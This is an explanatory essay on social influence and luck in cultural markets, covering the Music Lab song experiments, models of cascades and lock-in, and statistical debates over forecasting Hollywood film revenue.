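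Borghesi and Bouchaud's mathematical model suggests that this unpredictability might not persist in larger markets. In the model, a person downloads a song if its general appeal, her own taste and the pull of its popularity together exceed a threshold. Unpredictability shrinks towards zero as the market grows if the pull is below a critical strength, but persists in a market of any size if the pull is above it. The physicists estimate the critical strength at 0.29, and the pull at 0.17 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. If they are right, the unpredictability of the first experiment would vanish in a large enough market, while the second experiment was close to the critical strength. These estimates are rough, because the model treats playing and downloading a song as one decision. But *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019) also reports an experiment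 with longer trials, and the better option eventually came out ahead in every trial.

Page layout also matters. People tend to click near the top of any list, and Hashemi and colleagues found that they did so in the second experiment's independent group, even though its lists were in random order. The markets' ranked lists put the current leader at the top, so some of the extra unpredictability may have come from that position rather than from listeners' interest in what others had chosen. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes a later experiment in which ranking increased unpredictability more than social influence did, and another, in a supervised computer laboratory, that found no effect of social influence. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, also report experimental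 evidence that social influence need not make a market unpredictable. But layout can't explain the extra unpredictability in the first Music Lab experiment, because each visitor saw the songs in a different order.

The choice of songs also affected the result. About 42,000 bands had pages on PureVolume, many with very poor recordings, but the researchers sampled only from the roughly 1,000 that paid. A wider range of quality would probably have made the winners easier to predict. The researchers expect that success would have been less predictable if the songs had been closer in quality. Choosing obscure bands also removed reputation as a predictor, and on Twitter an account's past success was by far the best predictor of its future success.

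Other differences suggest that real markets are less predictable than the experiment. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media all add to it, and they think a larger choice of songs would also have increased unpredictability. But a label knows its own advertising budget before release, so some of this extra influence could make sales easier to forecast. The Music Lab figures therefore don't set a lower or upper limit on the role of luck in real album sales.

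Finally, independent popularity is only an estimate of a song's appeal. The independent groups made 1,578 downloads in the first experiment and 2,192 in the second, or about 33 and 46 per song. A song with 33 downloads could easily have had 27 or 39 with another group of similar listeners. This sampling error weakens correlations, so a forecaster who knew each song's exact appeal would have explained somewhat more than 55% and 31% of the variation. A forecaster who knew each song's average success across many markets where people see download counts could have done better still, because that average also reflects how appeal and social influence combine. The limit on prediction was therefore higher than those two percentages, but still below 100%.

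### What the experiments leave open about experts

The researchers showed that visible download counts made similar audiences choose different winners from the same songs. They also conjectured that social influence, rather than poor judgement, explains the failures of publishers and studios, but this evidence does not establish that.

No expert made a forecast in these experiments. The researchers showed the DJ and the music editor a list of bands and songs to check that the music was unknown, but did not report asking them which songs would succeed. The imaginary executive started with the choices of about 1,400 listeners. A real executive hearing a recording for the first time would have to work out from the recording alone what those listeners would like, and she might be bad at it.

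The researchers could have tested the conjecture by having music executives rank the same 48 songs before anyone voted, then comparing the rankings with the results in the independent group and the eight markets. Accurate forecasts for the independent group and poor ones for the markets would have supported the conjecture. If the executives had done badly even for the independent group, where luck had little effect, the likelier explanation would have been that they did not know what listeners wanted.

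## How early choices shape later ones, and when crowds correct them

Visitors to the Music Lab chose whether to play a song and then whether to download it. A high download count could have made them more likely to play the song, or it could have made them like the song more when they heard it. A forecaster needs to know which. If counts affect only what people play, a stable share of listeners will like each song, and a record label could measure that share by playing the song to a small private audience. If counts also affect what people like, that measurement may no longer hold once the song is on sale.

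### Playing a song and downloading it

Krumme and colleagues built a model of the Music Lab around these two steps. In the first, a visitor picks a song to play:

chance of playing song i = v_i × (α × A_i + D_i) / (sum of v_j × (α × A_j + D_j) over all songs j)

Here v_i is the visibility of the song's position on the screen, meaning how often people click on that spot regardless of which song is there. A_i is the appeal of the song's title and band name, D_i is its number of downloads so far in that market, and α is a constant that sets the balance between appeal and downloads. In the second step, the visitor downloads the song with a probability equal to its liking rate. If she does, D_i goes up by one, and the next visitor sees the new count but not the number of plays.

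The appeals of all the songs add up to 1, so α acts like a number of imaginary downloads divided among the songs in proportion to their appeal before the market opens. The larger α is, the more real downloads it takes to outweigh them. The best fit was α = 900 for the experiment with a random grid and α = 200 for the one with a ranked list. Each market ended with about 1,000 real downloads, so by the end the counts mattered about as much as appeal in the grid experiment and five times as much in the list experiment.

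Simulated markets came close to the real ones. For the ranked list, the model gave an unpredictability of 0.012 and a Gini coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.0127 and 0.51 in the experiment. For the grid, it gave 0.0072 and 0.40, compared with 0.008 and 0.35.

Krumme and colleagues conclude that social influence affected only the first step. They argue this partly because a song's appeal and its liking rate were almost unrelated (R² = 0.012). But they measured both in the independent group, where nobody saw any counts, so this result can't show how seeing counts affects a listener. The model's close fit is better evidence, because the model applies the independent group's liking rates to markets where people did see counts. However, the researchers chose α to match the results, which could have hidden a modest effect on liking.

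### Forty-eight identical songs

The model is a version of Pólya's urn, a classic problem in probability. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of coloured balls, then puts it back with another of the same colour. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely next time.

Suppose that all 48 songs have the same appeal, liking rate and visibility, and that α is 200. Each song then starts with 200/48, or about 4.2, imaginary downloads. After 100 real downloads, the total is 300. A song that has received six of them has a weight of 10.2 and a 3.4% chance of getting the next one, while a song that has received none has a 1.4% chance. The first song's lead is due to luck, but the process doesn't tend to shrink it, because on average a song's share of the total weight after the next download equals its current share.

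Later downloads also move the shares less. When the total is 300, one download changes a song's share by up to a third of a percentage point. When the total is 1,200, it changes the share by less than a tenth of a point. Each song's share therefore wanders at first and then settles. Across many reruns, the final shares have a mean of 1/48, or about 0.021, and

standard deviation = √[(1/48) × (47/48) / (α + 1)] ≈ 0.010

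The standard deviation is about half the mean, so it would be common for one song to end with three times the share of another that is exactly as good. This is *path dependence*, in which a final outcome depends on the order and accidents of early events. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2018) likewise proves that when two equally good products have equally visible positions, their market shares settle at random values.

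After 1,000 downloads, a song's shares in two such markets would differ by about 0.012 on average, almost exactly the unpredictability measured in the real ranked-list experiment. But with identical songs, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, would be just under 0.3, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 in the experiment. In this model, the rest of the inequality has to come from differences between the songs and between their positions in the list.

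Krumme and colleagues also simulated the ranked-list market for 100,000 plays, 40 times as many as in the experiment, using the real songs' appeal and liking rates. With visible counts, unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, while without them it fell from 0.005 to 0.00005. The last figure is probably too low, since 40 times as many plays should reduce sampling error only about sixfold, to roughly 0.0008, but unpredictability without visible counts would still shrink towards zero as the market grew.

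Better songs gain on worse ones in this model, but slowly. For example, 50% of listeners might download one song and 40% might download another that is equally visible. If the better song starts with a quarter of the other's total (downloads plus appeal), it catches up only after its own total has grown about 1,000-fold and the other's about 250-fold.

### Turning the ranking upside down

Salganik and Watts tested how well good songs recover from a bad start in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. After participants had built up real download counts for 48 songs, the researchers inverted the counts in two markets. The most popular song swapped its count and position with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. The site then added new downloads to these false totals. Another market kept its true counts, and an independent group saw none.

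For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, as later visitors downloaded the promoted songs more and the demoted songs less. The very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs in total after the inversion, probably because the songs that earlier visitors had liked least now came first in the list, so more plays ended without a download.

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed these markets in *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes*. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the demoted song had the greater independent popularity. The promoted song's advantage shrank after the inversion in all 20 of those pairs, in both markets. Both accounts can be right, because a promoted song can do much better than it would have with its true count and still lose ground to its rival.

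In the second half of the period after the inversion, the originally most popular song received 99 downloads in one market, while the originally least popular song received 58. In the other market, they received 75 and 74. Van de Rijt counts both results as recoveries, but the second is better described as a tie. A tie between the most and least popular of 48 songs suggests that the false counts were still having a large effect.

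A result from the same experiment seems to contradict the claim by Krumme and colleagues that counts affect only which songs people play, not whether they download a song after playing it. People who saw the true counts downloaded 20.1% of the songs they played, compared with 14.3% in the independent group.

One answer is that people were playing songs that listeners like more. The overall download rate is an average of the songs' liking rates, weighted by how often people play each song, so it rises when counts lead people to play well-liked songs more often, even if nobody's opinion of any song changes. This happened in the long simulation by Krumme and colleagues, where downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 plays although every song's liking rate stayed fixed.

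The increase from 14.3% to 20.1% is larger, at 41%. If plays are unrelated to liking when people can't see counts, and proportional to a song's liking rate when they can, the overall rate rises by a factor of 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the liking rates divided by their mean. A 41% increase requires a c of about 0.64, so liking rates would have to vary widely, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points around a mean of 14. A ranked list could produce the same increase with less variation by concentrating plays more heavily on the best songs. People playing better songs more often could therefore explain the whole increase, but we can't tell from the two overall rates whether it did.

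A direct test has to compare how often people like the same item with and without visible counts. Abeliuk and colleagues did this with ten science news stories, which 1,621 people could read and then recommend. They found no sign that a story's position, or the way the site ranked and labelled the stories, changed the share of readers who recommended it. But each story averaged only about 40 readers under each of the four arrangements, so the test could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The evidence suggests that counts mostly affect what people try, at least when the counts come from strangers, but they may also have a smaller effect on what people like.

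### Information cascades

In the Music Lab, a person who doubted the crowd could play a song and judge it for herself. In other settings, people have to choose with only weak information of their own, so copying others can be sensible even when the crowd is wrong.

In a simple guessing game, one jar has two red balls for every blue ball and another has two blue for every red. A coin toss decides which jar to use. People take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which jar they think it came from. If the first two people both say the mostly red jar, the third should say the same even if she draws a blue ball, because two red draws outweigh one blue. Her announcement then reveals nothing about her own ball, so the fourth person faces the same evidence and should also say red, as should everyone after that.

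This is an *information cascade*, a run of choices in which each person rationally ignores her own information and copies the people before her. Three of the economists who proposed the theory in 1992 review it in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). In the example, the first two draws both point to the correct jar with probability 4/9 and both point to the wrong one with probability 1/9. If the draws disagree, they cancel out and the next two people start afresh, assuming that anyone with evenly balanced evidence trusts her own ball. One cascade in five is therefore wrong, and it stays wrong however many people join it, because they are all relying on the two draws that started it.

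When people can inspect a product before buying it, crowds correct mistakes about bad products more reliably than mistakes about good ones. In a model by Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman, in *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods*, consumers see a product's total sales but not the order of earlier decisions. They are certain to eventually ignore a bad product, but they may also ignore a good one. People who inspect a bad product decline to buy it, so its sales stop attracting new customers. A good product that starts slowly may never get enough inspections to show that it is good. This fits the Music Lab finding that failure is easier to predict than success.

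### When a crowd corrects itself

Real people may also pay less attention to the crowd than the theory of cascades assumes. Van de Rijt derives a condition for *lock-in*, a state in which a less-liked option stays ahead because its lead keeps attracting choices. Let B be the option that most people would choose on their own and A the worse option. A can stay ahead only if the process reaches a point where

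chance that the next person chooses A ≥ share of earlier people who chose A

and most people still choose A. It isn't enough for A's popularity to attract some people who would have preferred B. It has to attract so many that A's share stops falling.

In his example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by accident 95% of the early choosers do. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd, they choose A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. The crowd has clearly influenced them, but they still choose A far less often than the early choosers did. Once there are as many later choosers as early ones, A's overall share is down to 75%. The next people choose A 45% of the time, so B begins to catch up. If people keep responding in this way, A's share eventually falls to 15%, the share who would choose it on their own.

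Van de Rijt applied this condition to earlier experiments that had made a worse or equally good option look popular. In the oldest, which Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s, people said which of three lines matched another line after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. In another, people guessed which of two urns a coloured ball came from, much as in the example above. Others used real petitions, projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter, and wine.

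| Experiment | Share of earlier choices that favoured the promoted option | Share of later choices that favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lines, all the others wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Matching lines, one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing the urn, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Guessing the urn, small wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Signing petitions | 99% | 52% |
| Kickstarter, four early donations against none | 100% | 89% |
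| Kickstarter, four early donations against one | 80% | 66% |
| Two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| A wine with added vinegar against one without | 88% | 17% |

In every row, the share in the last column is smaller, so the promoted option was losing ground. In the urn task, which is used to study information cascades, people earned money for correct guesses and would have done better to copy a large majority, but many relied on the ball they had drawn. Those guesses gave later people new information, which kept the crowd from settling on the wrong urn.

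Some of these comparisons are rougher than others. Kickstarter donors did not choose between two projects, so van de Rijt had to calculate a share from the number of donations each group of projects received. Most of the experiments also measured the response to only one or two levels of popularity, so a share that fell from 64% to 57% might have stopped falling before it reached 50%.

He also compared the first and second halves of the downloads in each market of the original Music Lab experiments. If the markets were correcting themselves, later downloads should have followed independent popularity more closely. They did in all eight markets with a random grid, where the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 he calculated for people choosing without counts. With the ranked list, the correlation rose in seven of the eight markets, from 0.57 to 0.66 on average,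 but stayed below the comparable figure of 0.75. In the remaining market it fell, and the song that led every other market trailed another song in both halves.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the process would end, so van de Rijt ran a larger one with 5,068 paid Mechanical Turk workers. They made seven choices between two options, including wallpapers, pieces of music, film stars running for president and proposals to help the environment. He picked pairs that were hard to choose between. Among people who saw no counts, the worse option in each pair received 31% to 41% of the choices.

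Other participants saw counts that began with more than 100 false choices for the worse option and fewer than ten for the better one, which gave the worse option about 93% support. The first 100 people chose the worse option about half the time. As its displayed lead shrank, people chose it even less often, and the better option overtook it in all seven cases. Over the whole experiment, the worse option received between 34% and 43% of the choices, only slightly more than when people saw no counts.

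Van de Rijt's conclusion is about which option ranks first. He doesn't dispute that social influence can make a song's market share unpredictable or exaggerate a good song's lead. Luck can therefore still affect how big a hit becomes, even in a market that eventually ranks the songs correctly.

### How a worse option stays ahead

The same study also produced lock-in by limiting newcomers' options. In another group of 550 people, each newcomer could choose only from the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer recorded that option for the newcomer. When 93% of earlier choices are for A, only about 13% of newcomers can choose between two options.

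This rule greatly weakens the condition for lock-in. Let p be A's current share and c the chance that someone who can choose between A and B picks A. A newcomer ends up with A if both earlier participants picked it, or if they picked different options and she picks A:

new share of A = p² + 2p(1 − p)c

The new share is larger than p whenever c is more than one half. With free choice, at least 93% of newcomers would have to follow the crowd to maintain a 93% share. With restricted exposure, a bare majority of the few who have a choice is enough. In the experiment, A won more than half of the people with a choice in two of the seven cases, the election (53.6%) and the environmental proposals (55.1%), and only those two locked in.

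Van de Rijt argues that inferior products stay popular in real life more often because people never come across the alternatives than because they like to imitate. A bookshop that stocks only bestsellers, for example, restricts what its customers can find. The ranked list in the Music Lab was a milder restriction, because visitors could play any of the 48 songs but were more likely to play those at the top.

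A worse option can also stay ahead if people respond strongly to which option is ahead. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues identify a sudden jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it overtakes its competitor. They find that lock-in can occur when this jump is larger than the effect of the difference in quality.

Suppose that 40% of people would choose A on their own and 60% would choose B. If leading adds 15 percentage points to an option's support and trailing subtracts 15, A gets 55% of new choices when it leads and can stay ahead indefinitely. If the effect is only five points either way, A gets 45% even when it leads, and B overtakes it. An experiment that starts the leader with a 93% share could miss this jump in support from taking the lead if the leader's share falls steadily to near 50%, then stops. The share did not stop there in any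 of van de Rijt's seven cases with free choice, but it could with other products.

A list sorted by popularity can create a jump of this kind, because a song that overtakes a rival moves into a more visible position. Suppose again that two songs have liking rates of 50% and 40%, and that the worse one is at the top. If the top position attracts twice as many plays as the next, then relative to their current totals, the leader gains 80 downloads for every 50 the better song gains, and its lead grows. If the top position attracts only 10% more plays, the leader gains 44 for every 50, and the better song catches up. This may explain why songs could still change places in the Music Lab's long list, where neighbouring positions were about equally visible.

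### Ranking songs by how much listeners like them

Sorting by downloads therefore uses social influence twice, as Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*. A popular song has both a high count and a good position. A site can instead sort songs by liking rate and keep the counts visible. Extra attention alone then doesn't improve a song's rank, because more plays also give it more chances to disappoint people.

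Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that under this policy, in the model of Krumme and colleagues, the best-liked song eventually takes the entire market, whatever the early downloads were. In 400 simulations of a market with 50 songs and 20,000 plays, the best-liked song always received the most downloads, and its total varied little. When songs were sorted by downloads instead, the results were highly unpredictable.

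The proof assumes that the site knows the songs' liking rates and that no two are equal. The rates must be the same for every visitor and must not change when people see the counts. The chance of playing a song must rise in proportion to its downloads, the catalogue must stay fixed, and the market must run forever. An executive could then predict the winner perfectly, but the market would be very unequal, with a negligible share for every other song, even one that listeners liked almost as much.

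Predictability depends most on the assumption of proportionality. In *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015) keep each song in a fixed position and replace the number of downloads in the model with that number raised to a power r. A larger r means that people respond more strongly to differences in popularity.

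When r is less than 1, the market has one stable outcome, and every song's final share depends on its liking rate and position. The shares stop changing when each song receives new downloads in proportion to the share it already has, which happens when

final share of song i is proportional to (v_i × q_i)^(1/(1 − r))

where q_i is the liking rate. Suppose that the two songs are equally visible and r is 0.5, so that people respond to the square root of the download count. The final shares are then in the ratio of 0.5² to 0.4², or about 61% to 39%, whatever happened early on. When r is exactly 1, the better song takes everything.

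When r is greater than 1, small leads grow faster than differences in liking can correct them. One song usually ends up with a monopoly, and which song it is depends on the market's early history. When r is 2, the better of the two songs wins if its share is above 44% and loses if its share is below that. Even an executive who knew both liking rates exactly would have to wait for the first results to see whether the better song's share was above 44%.

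In their experiment with science stories, Abeliuk and colleagues tested ranking by liking rate on people. They ran four separate markets of about 100 people under each of four arrangements. When the site sorted stories by recommendations and showed their popularity, a different story won in each market, and the winner took about 50% of the recommendations on average. When the site showed popularity but sorted by liking rate, two stories that readers liked about equally won all four markets between them, and the winner's average share was 35%. Unpredictability was also significantly lower (p < 0.01).

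The experiment gave this policy two advantages that a real site would lack. The researchers estimated each story's liking rate from all 16 markets together, while a real site sees only one history. They also used the same order in every market at any moment, so any error in their estimates affected all the markets alike, and markets that share an error look predictable when compared with one another. The result is still encouraging for a site that can first show new items to a random sample of visitors. Film studios would find it harder to achieve, because they can't reorder the whole market and people pay before they know whether they like the film.

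### When popularity makes a product more useful

In the examples so far, other people's choices changed what a person tried or believed, but a song sounded the same however many people downloaded it. Other products become more valuable as more people use them. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and a popular computer attracts more software. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed such markets in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

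In his model, customers arrive in random order, and each is equally likely to have a natural preference for technology A or technology B. Each technology's value to a customer grows with the number of people who have already adopted it, and the one she naturally prefers gets a fixed bonus. Suppose the bonus is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter adds 1. While neither technology leads by more than 10 adopters, all customers follow their own preferences, and the lead moves up and down like a tally of coin tosses. Once A leads by 11, even customers who naturally prefer B do better with A. Everyone adopts A from then on, so its lead keeps growing.

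In repeated tosses of a fair coin, either heads or tails will eventually lead by 11, after an average of 121 tosses. Someone who knew every customer's preferences but not the order in which they would arrive could predict that one technology would take over, but would have only a 50% chance of naming it. If earlier adopters added nothing to a technology's value, the same customers would split the market about evenly, and she could predict both shares.

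This kind of lock-in is harder to undo than a wrong information cascade, where people are mistaken and one person with convincing evidence can change their minds. Customers who join the leader in Arthur's market are choosing what is best for them given what others have done, and trying the alternative would only confirm this.

Films and songs can share some of this property. Krumme and colleagues give the example of someone who reads a book because a close friend recommended it and they want to discuss it with her. In the Music Lab, the download counts came from strangers, so choosing a popular song offered no such benefit. Popularity probably influences people more when they choose a television series that everyone at work is talking about than when they choose a song by an unknown band.

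### How long early luck lasts

Early luck can last indefinitely if a lead attracts enough new choices to maintain itself. The evidence so far suggests that popularity counts alone rarely sustain a lead this way when people can easily compare the options. A lead is more likely to last when the leader is much easier to find, when people strongly favor whatever ranks first, or when popularity makes a product more useful. Luck also lasts when the options are equally good, because the crowd then has no mistake to correct.

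In other cases the effect of early luck fades, but how long this takes depends heavily on how closely people follow the crowd. In van de Rijt's example, suppose the 95% early share comes from 100 people. If later people weigh the crowd and their own taste equally, the better option takes the overall lead after about 520 choices in total. If they give the crowd a weight of 90%, this takes about 390,000 choices. Neither market meets the condition for lock-in, so both have the same long-run outcome.

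Many products don't have that long. A film may spend only a few weeks in cinemas, and new songs arrive before listeners have worked out which of the old ones are good. Krumme and colleagues doubt that a real market would reach even several thousand plays without outside interference, such as advertising. A good film that opens badly may therefore miss most of its potential ticket sales, even in a market that would eventually have corrected itself.

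## Forecasting film revenue before release

A studio chooses a film's script, budget and cast long before it sells a ticket. In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, De Vany and Walls (1999) argued that nobody can know at that point what the film will earn. They studied 2,015 films released in the United States and Canada between 1984 and 1996 and concluded that revenue forecasts have "zero precision". They presented this as a formal version of Goldman's "Nobody knows anything."

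Their argument starts from how unequally films earn. In 1982–84 prices, the average film in their sample earned $17.0 million at the box office, but the median film earned $6.9 million, and about 71% of films earned less than the average. Revenue therefore has a *heavy tail*, meaning a few extreme outcomes make up much of the total.

### Why the variance can be infinite

De Vany and Walls described the biggest hits with a Pareto distribution:

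chance that revenue exceeds x = (k / x)^α

Here k, which they set at $40 million, is the level at which the tail begins. The exponent α controls how quickly larger successes become rare, so enormous hits are more common when α is smaller.

Suppose α is 1.5. A film that has passed $40 million then has a (1/2)^1.5, or about 35%, chance of passing $80 million. A film that has passed $80 million has the same chance of passing $160 million, and so on for each further doubling. If revenue followed a bell curve, each doubling would be much less likely than the one before.

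This makes the variance infinite. If the films are sorted into bands of $40–80 million, $80–160 million, $160–320 million and so on, each band holds about 35% as many films as the band below it. Their revenues are twice as large, though, so the squares of their revenues are four times as large. Each band therefore adds 0.35 × 4, or about 1.4, times as much to the average squared revenue as the band below, and the total grows without limit. The mean is still finite, because each band adds only 0.35 × 2, or about 0.7, times as much to it as the band below. In general, a Pareto distribution has an infinite variance when α is 2 or less and a finite mean when α is above 1.

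De Vany and Walls estimated α separately for revenue above $40 million and for profit above $10 million, with these results:

| Films | Exponent α | Chance of doubling | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, all films | 1.91 | 27% | infinite |
| Revenue, films with a star | 1.72 | 30% | infinite |
| Revenue, films without a star | 2.26 | 21% | finite |
| Profit, all films | 1.36 | 39% | infinite |
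| Profit, films with a star | 1.26 | 42% | infinite |
| Profit, films without a star | 1.51 | 35% | infinite |

The exponent of 1.5 in the example is therefore close to their figure for the profits of films without stars. Revenue has a thinner tail than profit, and by their estimate, its variance is finite for the 1,689 films without a star, which make up 84% of the sample.

In statistics, precision is one divided by the variance, so infinite variance means zero precision. De Vany and Walls accept that a forecaster can estimate average revenue but argue that the margin of error around any forecast has no bounds.

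### Dollars, logarithms and ranks

This argument applies only to forecasts in dollars. If revenue follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, its natural logarithm has a finite standard deviation of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which is a factor of roughly two in revenue. A film's rank among the year's releases also has a finite variance, because the number of releases limits it.

A forecaster whose estimates were always exactly 10% too high or 10% too low would be valuable to any studio. But her mean squared error in dollars would be infinite, because it would be 1% of the average squared revenue, which is itself infinite. By this measure her forecasts would also have zero precision, although on a logarithmic scale her R² would be about 0.98. The prediction ceiling can also be undefined in dollars, because its formula can divide one infinite variance by another.

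Even in dollars, a forecaster can give a range with definite limits. If the exponent is 1.5, 90% of the films that pass $40 million finish between about $41 million and $295 million. That range is very wide, but a studio can plan with it. De Vany and Walls similarly recommend estimating the chance that a film will pass a given level instead of its exact revenue.

Changing the scale does not solve the problem, though. Studios care about errors in dollars, and an error by a factor of two matters far more for a film expected to earn $300 million than for one expected to earn $3 million. A forecaster can have a good R² on a logarithmic scale and still badly misjudge the few films that determine whether the studio has a good year.

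### Is the variance really infinite?

The exponent of 1.91 estimated for all films depends on a small share of them. De Vany and Walls put the share of films that gross more than $40 million at about 8%, which would be about 160 films in their sample. The standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of that number, or about 0.15, so the true exponent could easily be above 2, where the variance is finite.

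A film's revenue has a limit, because there are only so many people to buy tickets. According to a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog (2009), De Vany writes of infinite variance through much of his book on the film business, then admits at the end that this is not literally true and describes the variance as unstable and generally growing over time.

Other curves fit the data too. In *Modelling heavy tails and skewness in film returns*, Walls (2005) examined the logarithm of revenue for 1,989 films. The distribution was lopsided, with more extreme failures than extreme hits, but its tails were about as thin as a bell curve's. Tails that thin would give revenue a finite variance in dollars. But when Walls accounted for budget, stars, opening screens and other features, the remaining errors had heavier tails. The curve he fitted to them has a finite variance in logarithms, but taken literally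 it would make even the mean in dollars infinite. The two curves were fitted to the same films but give different results in dollars, because those results depend on hits larger than any in the data.

Voudouris, Gilchrist and colleagues (2012) made the most direct challenge to the claim that film revenue has infinite variance, in *Modelling skewness and kurtosis with the BCPE density in GAMLSS*. They call the claim a "poorly supported conclusion" that resulted from using Pareto-type distributions, and they blame it for the belief that nobody can predict revenue. They instead calculate the probabilities of different revenues from a more flexible distribution, whose centre, spread, skewness and tails can all change with a film's circumstances.

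But their forecasts start after the film has opened. *The GAMLSS Framework*, a set of slides by co-author Stasinopoulos (2013), describes the data as 4,031 American releases from 1988 to 1999. The task was to predict each film's revenue after its first week from its first-week revenue, number of screens and type of distributor, with revenues and screens in logarithms. Predictions from such early signals can show that a cinema owner can forecast a film's remaining revenue in its second week, but not that an executive could have forecast its revenue when approving the script.

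### Why a studio can profit from films it can't predict

The economic historian John Sedgwick, a co-author of the 2012 paper, also wrote a different reply to De Vany and Walls with Pokorny. In *Somebody Must Know Something!*, they argue that researchers should study a studio's whole portfolio of films. Much the same companies have dominated Hollywood for about a century, which would be surprising if the business were as risky as single films suggest.

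A studio with no idea which of its films will succeed can still have a fair idea of what they will earn together, because averaging over many films reduces the variation. In De Vany and Walls's sample, revenue had a standard deviation of $26.8 million, more than one and a half times the mean. If a studio releases 20 such films and their results are independent, the standard deviation of their average revenue is 26.8/√20, or about $6.0 million, which is 35% of the mean. With 100 films, it falls to 16%.

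An infinite variance would weaken this effect without removing it. If the mean is finite, the typical error in the average of n films shrinks by a factor of about n^(1 − 1/α), where α is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, averaging 100 films makes the error about 4.6 times smaller, compared with 10 times if the variance were finite. With the exponent of 1.91 that De Vany and Walls estimated for revenue, the error becomes about 9 times smaller, so a portfolio is almost as useful as it would be with a finite variance. De Vany and Walls themselves suggest that studios might do better to choose portfolios than to approve films one by one.

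Sedgwick and Pokorny found that all seven major studios they examined were profitable over 1988 to 2009 as a whole, with a combined return of 34.4%. Before 2000, annual returns were comparatively low and volatile, and usually fewer than half of the studios' films made money. By 2009, 90% were profitable. Their earlier study, *Profitability trends in Hollywood, 1929 to 1999* (2010), found that the industry as a whole had been relatively stable and profitable, although rates of return and market shares varied a great deal.

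De Vany and Walls reported much worse results, with only about 22% of films breaking even. Much of the difference comes from accounting. They credited each film with only half of its North American box office, while Sedgwick and Pokorny also count foreign sales, television and home viewing, and estimate that about 80% of revenue now comes from outside cinemas.

The studios also changed the films in their portfolios. According to *Lecture 2 Hollywood Economics*, the most expensive 3% of films from 1930 to 1942 returned 2.9%, compared with 13.8% for cheaper ones. From 1988 to 1999, the most expensive 4% returned 36.6%, compared with 22.6% for the rest. Sedgwick and Pokorny add that many of the later expensive successes were sequels, whose audiences already knew the characters.

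Reliable profits don't prove that a studio's executives can pick hits. A studio that chose scripts at random could also earn them if the average film made money, and today's major studios are the ones that survived. Averaging across many films also doesn't reduce losses that the films share, such as those from a recession or a fall in cinema attendance.

### Forecasts from the budget and the cast

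Judging whether someone knows something about a single film requires looking at actual forecasts and when the forecaster could have made them. Before production, a studio knows the planned budget, the genre, the likely cast and whether the film is a sequel. De Vany and Walls used these facts, along with the age rating and year of release, to estimate the chance that a film would earn at least $50 million. Their model had a pseudo-R² of 0.31, a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes. Having a star was associated with a 13-percentage-point higher chance of earning that much.

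Even these inputs slightly favor the forecaster. A film gets its final budget and age rating only after shooting. De Vany and Walls also identified stars from industry lists of powerful people, and they acknowledge that someone may be on such a list because of a recent lucky hit.

Walls found similar patterns in revenue. Films with twice the budget earned about 67% more, and films that opened on twice as many screens earned about 21% more. Films with a star earned about twice as much as similar films without one. (Walls gives the difference as 7.5%, but his coefficient of 0.73 on log revenue implies a factor of e^0.73, or about 2.1.) These averages across films don't show that hiring a star would double a given film's revenue, since stars can choose the most promising projects.

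Profit was much harder to predict. Stars, genre, rating, year and sequel status together gave an R² of only 0.12. De Vany and Walls see this as confirmation that nobody knows anything, but they also remark that if profits were predictable, everyone would make them. The second point weakens the first, because when everyone expects a film to do well, its star can demand more money and the studio will spend more on effects. The predictable part of revenue then goes into costs, and the remaining profit is mostly surprise.

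With more information from before release, forecasters can place a film in roughly the right revenue range. *Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success Based on Wikipedia Activity* describes a neural network by Sharda and Delen that sorted films into nine revenue classes, from "flop" to "blockbuster". The network chose the correct class for 36.9% of the test films and came within one class for 75.2%. If the classes were equally common, random guessing would be right 11% of the time, and always choosing the middle class would come within one class 33% of the time.

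### Asking a crowd of insiders

Much of what people in the film business know about a coming release is never recorded in a database. Court, Gillen and colleagues tried to collect this knowledge through two betting games played by professionals who knew the Australian film industry.

In the first, Boxoffice Prophecy, players had an hour to bet token money on ranges of opening-weekend revenue. The winners shared the pool in proportion to their bets, as at a racetrack. If 30% of the money is on the range from $2 million to $3 million, the crowd estimates a 30% chance that revenue will fall in that range. Players could see the bets so far and change their own.

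The resulting probabilities were well calibrated. About 10% of films finished in the lowest tenth of their predicted distributions, about 10% in the next tenth, and so on. The forecasts for art-house films were weaker. As with the retweet forecasts of Bakshy and colleagues, the probabilities could be well calibrated even if the crowd knew little about each film.

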